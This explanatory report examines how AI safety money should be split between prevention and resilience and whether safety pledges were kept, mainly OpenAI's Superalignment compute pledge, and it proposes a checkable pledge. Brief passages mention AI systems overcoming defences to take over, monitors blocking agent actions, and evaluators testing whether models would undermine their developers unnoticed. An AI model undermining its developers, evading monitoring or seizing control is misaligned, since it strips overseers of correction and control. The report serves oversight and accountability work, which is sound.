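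In older growth models by Jones and by Leopold Aschenbrenner, by contrast, society shifts resources towards safety as it becomes richer, because additional consumption adds less and less to people's welfare. Gan's result differs partly because the danger in his model ends with the 18 months, and partly because safety learning depends on the share of compute rather than the amount. If useful experiments require a very large amount of compute, waiting would look better.

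Spending more on safety also means spending less on something else, such as capability research. Slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time, but it prolongs exposure to each generation of models and delays benefits for customers. Gan finds that taking money from capability research sacrifices less than taking it from serving customers when capability research uses more than about 64% of a company's compute. According to one leading company's accounts, at least 73% of its compute goes to uses other than serving paying customers, though some of that may be internal use rather than capability research.

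### Prevention or resilience

The main argument for putting most of the money into prevention is that a loss of control might be permanent. Gan models it as a state from which humanity cannot return. If no response could help, even an inefficient prevention programme should get the whole budget, as in the river town. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) argues on similar grounds that progress on alignment and governance is urgent.

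Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence and want it to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so making one company's model safe would not stop people from misusing another. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi and colleagues make the same point by noting that the cost of training a leading model from 2020 fell by about nine tenths within two years. They want societies to prepare to restart a power grid after an AI-assisted attack, or rerun an election after a successful deception.

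Founders Pledge also argues that resilience helps against several threats at once and still works when prevention fails. It expects prevention to become harder as companies and countries race each other. Narayanan and Kapoor warn in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that drastic measures to control a supposed superintelligence could make matters worse if AI turns out to resemble past technologies.

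The claim that resilience is neglected is hard to check. Founders Pledge says that a large proportion of AI safety money goes to prevention, but gives no breakdown. The resilience grant it gives as an example was $156,770 for research on how the US government detects and responds to AI threats. The OpenAI Foundation's much larger "AI resilience" programme includes model safety, which is prevention, as well as biosecurity and cybersecurity. Ordinary spending on pandemic preparedness also protects against a virus designed with AI, though no one counts it as AI safety.

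Much of the dispute arises because people have different catastrophes in mind. The case for funding resilience is strong for misuse, because many people may have access to dangerous models, and hospitals or network defences can limit the damage. The case is weaker for an AI system that could overcome those defences. Founders Pledge replies that resilience can raise the level of ability a system would need to take over. That could delay a takeover, but the benefit would be small if AI passed the higher level soon afterwards.

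### What natural hazards cannot settle

Unlike a town facing floods, an AI company creates much of the risk that its safety budget is meant to reduce, and it can also reduce that risk by slowing down. Jones notes that the company's choices impose large harms on other people, and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. This is a reason to make developers pay for prevention. It is also a reason to be cautious about publicly funded resilience, which could encourage companies to take more risk, much as disaster aid can encourage towns to build on floodplains. Prevention can have a similar effect if better safeguards let a company release a more dangerous model sooner.

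The probability of a catastrophe is also disputed. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, while his own baseline is 1%. At 0.1%, optimal spending in his model would be zero. This disagreement matters most for the total budget. The original probability cancels out of the rule for dividing a fixed budget, so people who disagree about the danger could still agree on the split if they agreed on how well each defence works.

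There are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate how well safeguards prevent them, whereas engineers can compare flooded houses with raised ones. Companies can count the actions their safeguards check and block. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic's monitor examined more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked more than 20,000, or about one in 47,000. Like acres of treated forest, blocked actions measure work done rather than harm avoided, since most might have been harmless. Some resilience measures are easier to test because hospitals and computer networks already face outbreaks and cyberattacks, though an attack using advanced AI could be much worse than anything they have handled.

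## Whether pledges of resources for AI safety were kept

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known pledge of resources for AI safety, promising a fifth of its computing power to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Former insiders say the team it created for this research got far less. But the pledge was worded so loosely that a year later OpenAI could still claim to be keeping it.

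### What OpenAI promised and what the team received

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. It also announced a new team led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then use huge amounts of compute to scale up its work.

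The team lasted about ten months. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, who said it never received close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and let researchers request more between budgets, but its leaders routinely refused the team's requests. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas, though the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people.

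The sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Leike supported their account publicly, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Most of the sources thought the shortage had worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. One thought the shortage had existed from the start. Their agreement on the main point makes the shortage credible, but Kahn's article gives no figure for what the team received, so a delivery rate can't be calculated.

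### What the 20% could mean

OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. One of Kahn's sources said the figure could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% at first with most of the total in the last year.

The differences are large because AI companies add compute so quickly. If a company starts with 100 units of chips and doubles them every year, it has 100, 200, 400 and 800 units over four years, for a total of 1,500 unit-years of compute.

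| Reading of the pledge | Compute for safety, in unit-years | Share of all compute over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of the original chips each year | 20 | 1.3% |
| 20% of the original chips each year | 80 | 5.3% |
| 20% of all chips each year | 300 | 20% |

*Illustrative figures for a company whose chips double every year.*

The words "to date" limited OpenAI's pledge to a fifth of what it had already obtained, but they were easy to miss. The South China Morning Post left them out of its summary, which made the pledge sound like a fifth of everything OpenAI would obtain in four years.

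OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023 has become much less demanding as the company has grown. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren lists its later commitments to buy $250 billion of cloud computing from Microsoft and $300 billion from Oracle. If, for illustration, the compute secured by July 2023 was worth $10 billion, a fifth of it would be $2 billion, or less than 0.4% of the two contracts' combined value. The contracts may, however, run well beyond 2027.

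A fixed baseline also gives companies a reason to delay. In the example above, a company that gave safety no compute for three years could fulfil the smallest version of the pledge with 2.5% of its compute in the fourth. OpenAI's four years end in July 2027, so it could still keep the literal promise with a small share of its compute, but too late to help researchers who needed it in the first year.

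### OpenAI's reply

In July 2024, U.S. senators asked OpenAI what it was doing to provide the 20% it had promised or, if it did not plan to, what percentage it was devoting to AI safety research. OpenAI replied that it would continue to uphold its promise (BNN Bloomberg, 2024) but did not give a percentage. Altman then wrote that the company was committed to allocating at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company", according to NDTV.

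This reply is partly right. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI promised compute for a problem rather than for one team, and said many teams would contribute. Kahn's report is therefore strong evidence that the main team was short of compute, but weaker evidence that OpenAI broke the exact terms of its pledge.

In the same announcement, however, OpenAI described the new team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. Altman's version of the pledge could include that existing work, and it left out the July 2023 baseline and the four-year limit. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that emphasized testing models under development more than theoretical ways to control future ones. OpenAI had not promised the 20% for that approach, though it may be a sensible research strategy.

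OpenAI does not appear to have published any accounting of the pledge since then. The 20% it reported in August 2026 is the extra compute needed to monitor its models, not a measure of the pledge. According to Xataka, this monitoring is compulsory during certain kinds of training and testing for OpenAI's more capable models. It would count towards Altman's version of the pledge, but it is doubtful whether it would count towards the original, because monitoring today's models is different from finding a way to align much smarter ones.

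### Four other pledges

OpenAI did keep a commitment it made to the state of California. To restructure its business in October 2025, it signed an agreement with the state's attorney general. The agreement gave the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, a year to add one director who did not sit on the company's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined in September 2026, more than six weeks before the deadline. The critical website *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum, since nine of the foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. The commitment was easy to check because the signed agreement specified a number and a date, but appointing one person also takes far fewer resources than giving up a fifth of a company's compute.

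The foundation's grants are harder to judge. In March 2026 it pledged to give away $1 billion over the next year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). That is about 130 times the $7.6 million it gave in 2024. If the $130 million listed in the mid-2026 guide to grantmakers covers every cause, the foundation had delivered 13% of the pledge roughly a quarter of the way through the pledge period. When it made the pledge, it had not yet hired a director to run its grantmaking, so a slow start doesn't mean it will miss the target. Even full delivery would not show how much went to preventing AI catastrophes, because the money also covers health research, jobs and children's mental health. An earlier pledge of $25 billion has no deadline, so there is no date by which to judge whether the foundation kept it.

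In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give independent evaluators the same access to the company's systems as employees have. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot with the outside groups Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

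In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge, because the groups can use only some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers have. Apollo is sending six people for four months, or two person-years. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to hide a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Mowshowitz's criticism seems fair, but Altman never said how many evaluators OpenAI would admit or by when, so the shortfall cannot be measured precisely.

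Anthropic made a much larger financial pledge in October 2026, when it committed 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund, subject to stockholders' approval. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* reports that investors had valued the company at close to $1 trillion, which would make the stake worth almost $50 billion. Anthropic has not decided who will receive the money. Its example of an issue the fund could address is AI's effects on workers, so the fund may do little for safety research.

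| Pledge | Amount | Baseline | Deadline | Recipient | Verifier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI compute | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023, amount unpublished | July 2027 | Superintelligence alignment, later all safety work | None | Unknown, but the main team went short |
| OpenAI Foundation director | One person | One such director already | October 2026 | The foundation's board | California's attorney general | Met |
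| OpenAI Foundation grants | $1 billion | $7.6 million in 2024 | About March 2027 | Several causes, including AI resilience | No one named, but tax filings list total grants | At least $130 million by mid-2026 |
| OpenAI evaluators | Employee-level access | What employees can use | None | Outside evaluators | The evaluators, within limits on what they may publish | Partly met |
| Anthropic shares | 5% | The company's shares, date unstated | None | A fund within the company | No one named | Needed stockholders' approval when announced |

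### What a checkable pledge would state

OpenAI's compute pledge specified an amount and an approximate deadline. It lacked a published baseline, a yearly schedule, a clear definition of the work that counted, and outside verification. A better pledge would include all of these and say who controls the compute, since the Superalignment team could request more but had no power to require it.

Anthropic's estimate that safety took 6% of its research compute is a report of past use, so it cannot be kept or broken. News outlets disagree about what the 12% figure published with it means. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) describes it as safety's share of the compute used in research led by AI agents, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as AI-driven work's share of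 all research and development compute. A pledge of "12%" could be just as unclear unless the company stated what the percentage was a share of.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way to check such figures. Each company would log every computing job, including who ran it, on which chips and for how long. It would then convert usage on different chips to a common unit, classify the jobs and publish the totals. Dean and Larsen designed this to verify limits on research that makes AI more capable, but the same logs could show how much compute went to safety. They think a basic version would be too easy to cheat, and that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%.

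With illustrative numbers, a company that expects to use a billion chip-hours for research and development in 2027 could make this pledge:

> In 2027, we will offer at least 10% of our research and development compute, and at least 100 million hours on an H100 chip or its equivalent, for research on aligning AI systems more capable than those we sell. We will offer at least 20 million of these hours in each quarter. Our alignment team will control at least 60 million hours, on the same chips and with the same priority as other researchers. Work on monitoring, security and the safety of current products does not count. By 31 March 2028, an outside auditor with access to our logs will publish the hours offered, the hours used and the number of requests we refused. We will add any shortfall, plus 25% of it, to our minimum for 2028.

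A hundred million chip-hours would keep about 11,400 chips running all year. If the company's research compute doubled unexpectedly, the 10% pledge would require 200 million hours, and if it halved, the minimum would still guarantee 100 million. The quarterly rule prevents the company from leaving all of the hours until December. If the auditor's count could be 6% too high, the company would need to log 106 million hours to be sure it had provided 100 million. An error of six percentage points would be much more serious, because a reported 10% could then mean as little as 4%.

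The main drawback for the company is that publishing both the hours and the percentage would let anyone work out its total research compute, which it may want to hide from competitors. The auditor could instead publish only the percentage and whether the company had met the minimum. That would be less informative, but still better than relying on the company's word.

### Whether to promise spending or results

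A target for compute can reward waste. A team that must use 100 million hours may run poor experiments at the end of the year to reach the total. Some valuable safety research needs little compute, and a company could assign thousands of chips to a team with too few good researchers to use them. These are strong reasons not to treat a higher percentage as proof of better research, and they are why the draft pledge requires the company to offer the hours but doesn't require that all of them be used.

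It is a poor excuse for OpenAI's shortfall, however, because the Superalignment team's plan depended on large amounts of compute and the team kept asking for more. OpenAI had also chosen the 20% figure itself.

Pledging results instead of resources would avoid rewarding waste, but useful results are difficult to define in advance. In 2023, OpenAI set a goal of solving the core technical problems of superintelligence alignment within four years. It said that a solution would have to include evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community, but it did not say who would speak for that community or how many of its members had to agree. Simpler measures, such as the number of papers, would encourage researchers to publish many minor ones, much as acreage goals encourage foresters to treat the land that is cheapest to treat.

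A company has more control over the compute it provides than over what researchers discover, so it is fairer to hold it to a promise of a minimum amount of compute than to a promise of results. A company can also promise specific work without promising what the work will find. Apollo plans to publish two reports on its work at OpenAI, covering questions such as whether training gave models a reason to undermine their developers and whether OpenAI would notice if they tried. Anyone can check whether the reports appear, but judging their quality will take experts.
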